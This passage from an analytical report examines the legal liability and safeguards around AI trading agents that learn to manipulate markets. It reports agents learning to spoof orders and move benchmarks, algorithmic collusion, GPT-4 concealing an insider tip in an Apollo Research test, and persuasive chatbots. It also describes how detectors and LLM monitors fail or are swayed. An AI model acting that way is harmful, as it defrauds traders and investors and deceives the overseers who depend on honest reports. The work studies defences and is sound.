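The orders look like spoofing, and they clearly came from the firm's account, but intent is harder to establish. The agent's Q-learning table gives large bids a high value because profitable sales have tended to follow them, and nothing in the table resembles a decision to cancel. An investigator could remove the agent's ability to cancel and see whether it still learned to place the bids, which is a version of the test that Carroll and colleagues propose. But the ban on spoofing concerns what a person intended, and this test would show only what the software's behaviour depends on.

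The people involved had no such intention either. The developers knew that the agent could cancel orders, but every trading program can. Knowing that some orders will be cancelled is different from placing a particular order with the intent to cancel it.

If compliance staff notice that an agent's large bids almost never trade, and the firm leaves the agent running, a prosecutor can argue that the firm has adopted the agent's strategy as its own. The intent test therefore gives firms a reason not to look too closely. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that doesn't cover a firm that never thought to check.

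A regulator could also try other charges. The general ban on securities fraud requires "scienter", a guilty state of mind, but recklessness is enough under court decisions that the CFTC cites. One court defined recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading buyers or sellers. Each published experiment in which an agent learns to manipulate makes that danger more obvious, so a firm that releases an untested learning agent today has a weaker excuse than it would have had in 2015. Registered firms must also supervise their trading, and regulators don't have to prove an intent to manipulate to penalise a firm that neglects this duty.

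The securities lawyer Joe Hall argues that manipulation law has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents threaten this assumption "in a particularly direct way" (*The machine as a manipulator*, summarised in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with securities fraud and wire fraud laws. The problem is most serious in criminal cases. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) question federal officials' confidence that the existing laws are adequate.

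Language-model agents might make some cases easier to investigate, because they often write down their reasoning. When GPT-4 traded on an insider tip in Apollo Research's test, it wrote that it had to keep the tip secret. Such a note could help investigators, as Sarao's emails did, but it would not show that any person knew of the plan. It would be most useful as evidence if somebody at the firm had read it.

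### Developer, deployer or customer

When a trading firm builds and runs its own agent, there is a single defendant. But when an ordinary investor connects a language model to a brokerage account, control and knowledge are divided among the developer, the broker and the customer. The developer knows how it trained the model but may never see the trades, the broker sees the orders but not the reasons for them, and the customer may have asked only for a good return.

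Each party that might be liable can blame another. Hall observes in *The vanishing defendant*, another article in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* series, that liability depends on attributing conduct to people and assessing "their intent and control." An agent that makes its own plans over a long period conflicts directly with that approach.

Since January 2026, a defendant in a California civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the person suing still has to prove everything the claim requires, including intent if it is an element of the claim.

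### The European test

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), defines manipulation first by its effect on the market. Under Article 12, manipulation includes any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article specifically mentions algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies. Someone who placed such an order can defend it only by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the authorities have accepted.

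A French case suggests that a regulator may not have to prove much. *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT* describes a 2021 decision about the company Vitol under a similar law for wholesale energy. France's highest administrative court confirmed that an order can be manipulative if it is merely likely to send a misleading signal.

The purpose of an order still matters. A large bid from someone who wants to buy is a true signal of demand, even if they cancel it a second later because of bad news, while the same bid from a spoofer is a false one. To tell them apart, a regulator has to work out what the order was for, but it can do this from trading patterns, without evidence of what anyone was thinking. An annex to the regulation lists indicators, such as orders that change the best displayed price and are cancelled before they trade. The European Union does not treat these indicators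 as proof in themselves.

Byrd's agent would probably fail this test. A desire for profit would hardly count as a legitimate reason, since human spoofers have it too. The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model is harder to judge because it sometimes benefits when someone accepts its large offer.

The regulation also covers manipulation through completed trades. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments by Rauterberg, Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman in which agents learned to move a financial benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their size. The agents held a contract whose value depended on the benchmark, and their only objective was profit. Under two different reinforcement-learning methods, they learned to trade at a loss in the market and more than recover it on the contract.

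With invented numbers, suppose that 100,000 shares trade at $10 and an agent has agreed to sell another 500,000 at the day's average price. It buys 20,000 shares at $10.20. The average becomes:

(100,000 × 10 + 20,000 × 10.20) / 120,000 ≈ $10.033

The agent loses $4,000 on the 20,000 shares it buys if they are worth $10 each, but receives about $16,700 more for the 500,000 it sells. The traders who sold it the 20,000 shares are $4,000 better off. In the experiments, too, other traders gained overall, so they had no reason to report the agent. The people who lost money held contracts that depended on the benchmark, and they may never have traded in that market.

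European law prohibits any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. A person's knowledge matters only if they supplied false information to whoever calculates the benchmark. The table compares the likely results in some typical cases, based on a reading of the rules rather than on court decisions.

| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An agent learns to spoof futures and nobody at the firm knows | Probably not spoofing | Probably manipulation by the firm |
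| The firm sees the pattern and leaves the agent running | Strong evidence of intent | Manipulation, possibly a crime |
| An agent trades at a loss to move a benchmark | Usually requires proof of intent, but recklessness may be enough if it disrupts a futures settlement | Probably manipulation, whatever the firm knew |
| An agent praises a stock it owns, then profits from the effect on the price | A fraud case needs a misleading statement or omission and a guilty state of mind | Manipulation if it did not disclose its holding |
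| Rival agents separately learn to trade less | Lawful without an agreement | Probably lawful without an agreement or other coordination |

In Europe, liability for spreading false claims, as opposed to opinions, depends on whether the person who spread them knew or "ought to have known" that they were false. An operator whose agent invents news of a takeover could hardly claim to be surprised, because language models are well known for making things up.

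Intent still matters in Europe because EU law requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime only when somebody commits it intentionally. A spoofing agent that nobody noticed is therefore more likely to lead to a fine than to prison. If a company is responsible, individuals who took part in the decision can also be liable under the regulation, which raises the question of whether approving an agent counts as deciding on what it later did.

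A broad ban is also of little use if nobody detects the breach. The version of the regulation published by the European Union (2024) covers attempts too, and requires trading venues to report suspicious orders, including cancelled ones. But *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that Europe's fragmented markets make detection difficult, and that manipulators therefore do not face the full consequences of what they do. Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) warn in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of a paper written with Wolf-Georg Ringe, that both intent and causation may stop working as legal concepts when nobody can explain a self-learning algorithm's behaviour. Dropping the intent requirement does not solve the problem with causation.

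### Treating the agent's purpose as the firm's

American law could treat an agent somewhat like an employee. If a human trader spoofs on the job, the firm can be liable even if its directors knew nothing. If the law treated the agent's knowledge and purpose as the firm's, the firm could not avoid this liability by replacing the trader with software.

The analogy is weak because an employee has an intention that the law can transfer to the employer. With an agent, a court would first have to decide what a table of numbers or a neural network "intended", and experts could disagree about that for years. The rule would also be harsh on small investors. Someone who connected a popular agent to a brokerage account could be liable for intentional spoofing without knowing what spoofing is.

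### Recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Lowering the standard from intent to recklessness would make a firm liable if it ignored an obvious danger. It would also fit American law well, since courts have long experience with recklessness. But it might excuse the first firms whose agents discover a new kind of manipulation, because the danger would not have been obvious. When the CFTC consulted on its guidance, trade associations objected that without a requirement of manipulative intent, the rules would cover many legitimate practices that look just like the forbidden ones.

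Under a negligence standard, liability would depend on whether the firm took reasonable care. Senator Mark Warner's FAIRR Act, introduced in December 2023, would have removed the need to prove scienter when someone deploys AI, but excused those who had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Rauterberg points out that this exception turns what looks like strict liability into something close to negligence. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

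The weakness of a negligence rule is that nobody has yet settled which steps count as reasonable. A firm might test its agent in a simulator and find no spoofing, but the agent could later learn to spoof from live trading. If courts excused the firm, its victims would get nothing, but if courts held it liable, other firms would have little idea how much testing was enough. Regulators could settle this over time by publishing standards, though a firm might then do only the required tests.

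True strict liability would make the firm pay however careful it had been. It would give firms the strongest reason to find out what their agents do, and victims would no longer have to prove what anyone knew. But it would make the definition of manipulation much more important. If a regulator could punish cancelled orders for their effect alone, honest market makers might offer to trade less, and ordinary investors would get worse prices. Firms would also have to pay for behaviour that no available test could have revealed.

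Under any of these rules, the size of the penalty matters as much as the standard of proof. A penalty deters a profit-seeking firm only if:

chance of being caught × penalty > profit from manipulation

Byrd's agent made about $121,000 a day, while the traders who read the order book lost about $5 million. Suppose regulators catch one in ten firms that run such an agent. If a firm that is caught only has to hand back its profit, the expected penalty is about $12,000 a day and manipulation is still profitable. If it has to cover the traders' losses, the expected penalty is $500,000, and it deters manipulation as long as the chance of being caught is above about 2.4%.

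This is a problem for the approach that Rauterberg says many specialists prefer, which is to make violations easier to prove but penalties milder. Milder penalties are fairer to firms that meant no harm, but they deter only if regulators catch far more violators. The approach may still be better if regulators now lose most cases because they can't prove intent, since a severe penalty doesn't deter firms if regulators can't impose it.

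### Judging outcomes instead of agreements

None of these changes would cover the algorithms in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's collusion experiments, because holding back an order isn't a false signal under the spoofing rules. Competition law doesn't cover them either if there was no agreement. Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms, and that the case for change is even stronger when algorithms manipulate prices together.

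The alternative is to judge the result, for example by asking whether traders earned more than they would have under competition. In a simulation, economists can calculate the competitive profit because they know what the asset is worth and how many traders know its value, but a regulator knows neither. High profits could come from better research, and a small order could reflect caution about risk. The remedy would also be odd, since a regulator can hardly order a speculator to buy more shares.

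Another objection is fairness. Human traders who notice that aggressive trading hurts them all may lawfully hold back, as long as they don't agree with each other to do so. Punishing the same conduct only when software does it needs a justification. Goldstein would presumably answer that people rarely manage it without communicating, so the rule allowing it did little harm when it applied only to them.

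A regulator could instead test whether a firm's algorithm punishes a rival for overtrading, as Dou and colleagues did. Punishment would be better evidence of collusion than high profits, though the test would miss collusion that comes from over-pruning. If agents agree on prices in writing, as the vending-machine agents did, the dispute would be over whether the agents' promises bind their owners.

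### Persuasion and platforms

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits chatbots and other AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For large companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

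The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI covers systems that distort behaviour either as their objective or as an effect, but its use of the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. According to the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, which do not bind courts, the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback. On this reading, a lack of intent protects a manipulator less under the AI Act than under the American spoofing ban.

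The harm condition excludes much more, though the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage drug use among gullible users would probably meet every condition if its users were real people. Salvi and colleagues' bookselling chatbot changed many people's choices, but mostly between books they liked about equally, so it would be hard to show significant harm. Ordinary consumer law, which bans misleading sales practices, fits that case better. Harm would be even harder to show for a chatbot that shifts political opinions by ten points for a few weeks, because it's not clear what decision it caused or how a court would measure the damage.

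Groups of agents that each have a small effect on many people pose a different problem, because each post may do no significant harm on its own. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this by giving platforms duties. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year whether they create serious risks, including to elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Their assessments must cover fake accounts and automated misuse, as well as their own recommender systems. A platform can therefore break the law by neglecting a group of agents that somebody else runs, even if nobody ever identifies the operator. These duties would not apply to a small site such as Moltbook in its first days, and large platforms have plenty of room to dispute which measures are "reasonable".

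The United States has no comparable general law. California's 2019 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The law requires an intent to mislead, so the operator of an agent that decided on its own to pose as human could use the same defence as the owner of the spoofing agent. An operator can also avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the agent is a bot.

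The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers in commercial cases. It can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Its 2024 rule on fake reviews also bans buying fake followers or views for commercial purposes if the buyer knew or should have known that they were fake. Neither power applies well to political persuasion, and constitutional protection for free speech limits what lawmakers could add.

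American platforms are also largely immune from lawsuits over what their users post, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Rauterberg discusses a proposal by Elizabeth Anastasi to reform the section so that platforms can be held accountable for manipulative posts about investments. Tamra Manfredo would instead regulate financial influencers and make them disclose their qualifications and conflicts of interest. That would help only if the rule also covered accounts run by AI agents, since an agent may well have a conflict of interest even though it has no qualifications to disclose.

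### What officials have done so far

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other Democrats in the House of Representatives sent 13 questions about trading agents to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for ordinary investors, and when a developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer chooses an outside agent, whether similar agents could contribute to market manipulation, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

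The letter asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, had found no public reply by 13 August. Still, the SEC and the futures regulator were both developing frameworks for AI, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). But Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, had already praised the SEC's flexible treatment of electronic trading in the 1990s, which suggests that he would rather adapt old rules than write strict new ones. Hall, by contrast, calls on Congress to legislate promptly instead of relying on the case-by-case enforcement that regulators tried with crypto. He makes this argument in the last article of his series, summarised in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026).

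British regulators have chosen to work with existing law. On 30 October 2026, the competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how current rules apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will cooperate as more people use them. An earlier paper, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, took a similar approach. According to the law firm Ashurst, it describes regulators applying existing frameworks flexibly, each in its own field. Existing law is easier to apply to market manipulation in Britain than in the United States, because Britain kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation after leaving the EU.

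Some of the newest American proposals concern what an agent owes its user. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft bill, would require consumer agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a trustee must put a client's interests first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a similar duty of loyalty and notes that companies do not currently have to disclose conflicts of interest in their agents. Such a duty would help shoppers whose chatbot secretly promotes sponsored books, but not the traders on the other side of a spoofed order, because an agent that spoofs to enrich its owner does not breach a duty of loyalty to that owner.

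## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Safeguards can stop some manipulation before it reaches anyone, whereas penalties come after the damage, and only if somebody can prove a case. In simulations, developers have used training to discourage agents from spoofing, and order checks have blocked some improper trades, but both measures led to lost business. They also depend on the firm wanting its agent to behave. Exchanges and platforms can restrain firms that don't, though there is less evidence that they succeed, and honest users bear part of the cost.

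### Training an agent not to spoof

To keep his simulated trader from learning to spoof, Byrd reused his spoofing detector. It reads the agent's last 20 actions on the exchange and returns a score, Θ, from 0 for ordinary trading to 1 for spoofing. Whenever the agent closed a position at a profit, the software credited it with:

reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

A profit of $1,000 after a sequence that scores 0.9 therefore counts as $100, while the same profit after a sequence that scores 0 counts in full. The agent keeps the full $1,000 in both cases, but it learns from the adjusted figure, so it also places less value on the false bids that led to the sale.

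A second version changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves its rewards alone. Byrd's agent picks actions at random, with a chance proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's estimated value. The software tentatively adds each possible action to the recent history, gets a score Θ from the detector, and replaces Q with Q × (1 − Θ). If placing a bid has a value of 3 and waiting has a value of 2, the agent normally bids 73% of the time. If the bid scores 0.9 and waiting scores 0, the agent bids only 15% of the time. However, if an action's value is negative, a high score raises it towards zero and makes the action more likely. Scaling only positive values avoids this.

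The table shows average results per simulated day. The last column shows the combined losses of all ten traders who relied on the order book.

| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's profit | Order-book readers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
| Free to spoof, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7.02 million |
| Scaled-down rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
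| Adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

The guided agents made about a third as much profit as the unguided agent. However, that unguided agent bid for 2,500 shares at a time, which was not its best strategy. A version that bid for 1,500 shares made $120,997, and the guided agents made only about 17 or 18% of that.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents did not learn to spoof, but the readers' losses leave some doubt. Those losses fell by almost 90% but were still more than 50 times as large as when the agent could not spoof. The guided agents also earned about 40 times as much as a hand-written honest strategy in the same market. The guided agents may have spoofed occasionally, or misled the readers in ways that the detector scored as innocent.

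In testing, the detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms among half a million other sequences. But all the examples came from variants of one hand-written program, so the test mainly shows that the detector recognises that program's behaviour. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors at once. That would help, but an agent that trains against them still earns its full reward for any profitable manipulation they all miss.

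One weakness of penalizing recommender systems for shifting users' preferences is that a company has to give up revenue voluntarily, while its competitors may not.

### Checking orders on their way to the exchange

A broker can reject an agent's orders without knowing how the agent learned. Nandi and colleagues tested two Claude models in TradeGauntlet, a simulator whose order checks rejected any order that would have traded against one of the agent's own. The checks also limited the size of each order and the number of prices at which the agent could have offers waiting. A stricter version capped the agent's total on each side of the market.

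The strict checks removed all self-trading alerts, the only kind either model had triggered. They also cut Sonnet's two-sided trades (the quantity it both bought and sold) by about 15%.

Most of that cost was probably unrelated to the alerts. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, 9 broke the cap on the total, and only 16 would have been trades with itself. A broker could block only self-trading and presumably lose much less business, but it would give up protection against false orders spread over several prices. Neither model attempted this, but another agent might.

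The one-sentence reminder about conduct caused no detectable loss of trade for Sonnet. With the same reminder, Haiku made about a fifth fewer two-sided trades, and there was no detectable benefit because Haiku had hardly ever traded with itself. A firm therefore can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will suit another.

The checks also make an alert count almost meaningless. If the software rejects every order that would match one of the agent's own, an alarm for self-trading can never go off. Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for the size of orders. Their cap limited the agent's offers to twice the normal quantity in the market, but the corresponding alarm required three times the normal quantity. With a normal quantity of 20 lots, the agent could offer at most 40, and the alarm required 60. The count would be zero whether the agent was honest or pushed against the cap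 all day. The log of rejected orders is better evidence of the agent's behavior, although many rejections are innocent mistakes, as in ReguSim.

Rule-based surveillance can also miss manipulative patterns altogether. Nandi and colleagues trained a statistical detector on examples of manipulation, and it flagged all 2,400 manipulative sessions in their test. Those sessions were of the same general type as the training examples, so the detector might do worse on new kinds of manipulation. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker, but none of 400 sessions by other honest traders. If a broker blocked every flagged account, the honest traders hurt most would be large market makers, which other investors depend on to buy and sell.

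### Using one model to watch another

Firms could have a second language model review the first one's trades. In the surveillance half of ReguSim, Luo and colleagues showed four models 900 marked records from invented trading data, along with up to four records before and after each. Half of the marked records belonged to a scheme such as spoofing, wash trading or a pump and dump. The models' scores combine precision, the share of flagged records that really belonged to a scheme, with recall, the share of such records that the model flagged:

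F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one version of the data, the traders' names hinted at their roles. Another version was identical except that it used neutral labels instead of names.

| Monitor | F1 with revealing names | F1 with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% |
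| Fixed rules | – | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | – | 89.2% |

Hiding the names lowered the models' scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, so part of their apparent skill came from reading telltale names, which real manipulators don't trade under.

The remaining F1 scores are worse than they look, because a monitor could get 66.7% by flagging every record. Half the records were manipulative, so flagging them all would give 50% precision and 100% recall. Astra and DeepSeek scored below 66.7%, and Kimi and Claude Fable only slightly above it. Kimi found 92% of the manipulative records, but about two in five of its alerts were false. Claude Fable found 75%, and a quarter of its alerts were false.

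Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs a few measurements of the data, did much better than the language models. It had an advantage because Luo and colleagues trained it on 900 labelled examples from the same generator and gave the language models none. It made no errors in detecting spoofing, which is unlikely outside synthetic data. Real surveillance teams rarely have hundreds of confirmed cases to train on. Where they do, these results give them little reason to replace a cheap detector with a language model.

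Luo and colleagues also asked the models to audit 256 orders that an older trading agent had placed, half of which broke a rule or exceeded the agent's resources. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 invalid orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it wrongly accepted 19. An instruction to explicitly check each requirement reduced that number to 2 without causing Fable to reject any valid orders. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models.

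A firm can fix this at almost no cost by telling the monitor to check the order against the account, or by withholding the trader's explanation until the monitor has done so. In their survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues similarly rank an agent's account of its own reasoning as the weakest evidence and records from an exchange or broker as the strongest. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Reconstruction is also hard when several agents are involved. In one benchmark they cite, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

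### Tests before release and brakes during a crisis

European firms already have to test trading algorithms before using them. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's markets regulator expects them to apply these rules to AI. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and the briefing recommends they consider it when they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested, a particular risk with an agent that keeps learning.

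Firms must also install "hard blocks", which are limits on things like price and order size that a trader cannot override. A firm that uses another party's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The underlying rules bind firms, but ESMA (2026) calls the briefing a non-binding tool. After a flash crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA reviewed how firms used such controls. Most firms had them but applied them differently, and not always robustly.

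These rules work better against accidents than against manipulation. A stress test, for example, checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice their recent peak volume, and a spoofing agent could pass it easily. The rules also require firms to test that an algorithm doesn't facilitate abusive practices. That test needs a simulator whose traders react to false orders, and an agent can learn to spoof in the same kind of simulator.

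Language-model agents make testing even harder. Ren and colleagues point out that such an agent may decide differently when given the same information twice, and that its memory can influence later trades. The supplier can also update the model after the firm has tested it. In April 2026, American banking regulators replaced their guidance on testing models, but the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

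If a harmful agent gets through, an exchange can stop trading. American stock exchanges halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. Halts can help. During the flash crash of May 2010, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds in the contract that Sarao was spoofing, after which prices steadied and began to recover. But halts can also make a fall worse. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, partly because investors who feared a halt rushed to sell before it began.

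Neither outcome is much evidence about manipulation, which seldom moves prices far enough to trigger a halt. Sarao's first program typically moved the price by a small fraction of 1%.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need AI guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. These were research questions, not firm proposals, and the Bank was studying them through simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation centre. Breeden's main worry was that many agents would react in the same way, not that they would mislead anyone.

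The Bank of England's position hardened over the following months. In September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

A kill switch for one agent would be more precise than a halt for everyone, but somebody has to know which agent to stop. An agent that stops suddenly may also leave its owner with a large position that nobody is managing, and if many market makers stop together, other investors will struggle to find a buyer. Adding a public goal to an agent's objective requires turning "don't mislead people" into a number, which is the problem Byrd's detector was supposed to solve.

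### Labels and proof of personhood

Platforms can require accounts to disclose that they are automated or that AI wrote a post. Disclosure helps people notice influence more than it helps them resist it. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, a warning and labels made shoppers better at spotting the promoted books but did not clearly change which books they chose. Voters who knew that a model would try to persuade them still changed their minds.

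Labels also depend on operators telling the truth, or on software that can recognise AI-written text. People running a covert campaign will not label their posts, and readers may then take the missing label as a sign that a person wrote them. Platforms that apply labels themselves will sometimes get them wrong. Someone who uses AI to translate a post or to write despite a disability could lose readers because of a label meant for propaganda.

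Proof of personhood targets the number of accounts rather than what they post. A trusted body checks that someone is a real person and issues a credential that works for only one account on each platform. With suitable cryptography, the platform can confirm that the holder is unique without learning who they are. Agreement among accounts would then be more informative, because nine accounts would normally belong to nine people.

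People can sell or lend a credential, or let an agent post through their account. If renting a credential cost $20, renting one for each of the 500 fake accounts in Truong and colleagues' simulation would cost $10,000, which would deter a petty fraudster but is unlikely to deter a government.

How much anonymity people lose depends on how websites verify their users. From 2007 until 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Its Constitutional Court then struck down the rule as a restriction on free speech, and saw no clear sign that illegal posts had decreased. A credential that hides its holder's name would be less intrusive, but a dissident would still have to trust whoever issued it, and a hostile government might be the only issuer available. People without documents could be unable to post at all. Useful bots, such as those that post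 earthquake warnings, would need a separate kind of account with a person or organisation responsible for it.

### Slowing accounts down and spotting coordination

Limits on new accounts are less intrusive. A platform can restrict how often newcomers post or how widely it recommends their posts. A limit of 100 comments a day would have held the four accounts that flooded Moltbook to a combined 400 a day. Such a limit would do little against the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, which can wait it out. It would also hurt people who join a platform because something urgent has happened, such as witnesses to a disaster or the organisers of a sudden protest.

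Platforms can look for patient operators by examining how accounts behave together. Shared timing exposed the four Moltbook accounts, and overlapping reshares set the operators in the University of Southern California's simulation apart from ordinary users. But genuine supporters of a cause also share the same posts at the same time, often in words an organiser has suggested.

Even a good detector of hidden campaigns would flag many innocent users. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts belong to such campaigns, and a detector finds 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 9,000 campaign accounts and 9,900 innocent ones. If the platform banned every flagged account, more than half of the bans would fall on innocent users.

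Platforms could do less harm to real activists flagged by mistake if they discounted coordinated activity instead of banning accounts. The activists would lose some reach but could still post. In Truong and colleagues' model, a post shared by four closely coordinated accounts has an 80% chance of beating an equal rival shared by a single account. If the platform counted the four accounts as one, that chance would fall to 50%, which would remove the advantage a campaign gains from coordinating.

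Without data from the platforms, outsiders can't tell how well these safeguards work. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request such data from the largest services. Elsewhere, researchers have had to work without the companies' help, for example by paying people to install a browser extension, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Wider access puts privacy at risk, because records of who saw and shared what can reveal a person's politics or health even without a name. Publishing detection methods in detail would also help the operators that platforms are trying to catch.

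### Who is at fault, and who gets help

Some safeguards suit a careful firm whose agent did something the firm didn't expect, and others suit an operator who meant to deceive people.

| Safeguard | Where it places the fault | What it does for the people misled |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a detector | A well-meaning developer's reward | Reduces their losses |
| Order checks | The agent or customer, with an honest broker | Keeps some false signals out of the market |
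| Monitoring by another model | The agent, with an honest firm | Can help to trace their losses if the firm acts on alerts |
| Testing before release | A careless firm | Prevents some harm, mainly from malfunctions |
| Circuit breakers and kill switches | Nobody in particular | Gives them time, but completed trades usually stand |
| Labels | An operator who will disclose | Tells them to be wary, with little effect on choices |
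| Proof of personhood and account limits | An operator with many accounts | Makes apparent popularity more reliable |
| Discounting coordination | An operator with many accounts | Weakens false popularity without their having to notice it |
| Access for researchers | The platform's secrecy | Nothing immediately |

A firm that wants to manipulate would leave out the detector and the monitor, so regulators would have to require them, as Byrd suggests, or put the checks where the firm can't switch them off. European law partly does this already, by requiring a broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange to apply its own controls to their orders, whatever controls the clients have. On online platforms, the only comparable check on a propagandist is the platform itself, which earns money from the activity it would have to restrict.

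Hardly any of these measures repair harm that has already occurred. After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from those just before the plunge, which undid the losses of investors who had sold shares for pennies. Someone who lost one price step to a spoofer would not qualify. Platforms can at least tell people what happened. In early 2018, Twitter notified about 1.4 million Americans that they had followed or interacted with accounts linked to a Russian propaganda operation, more than a year after the election it had targeted.
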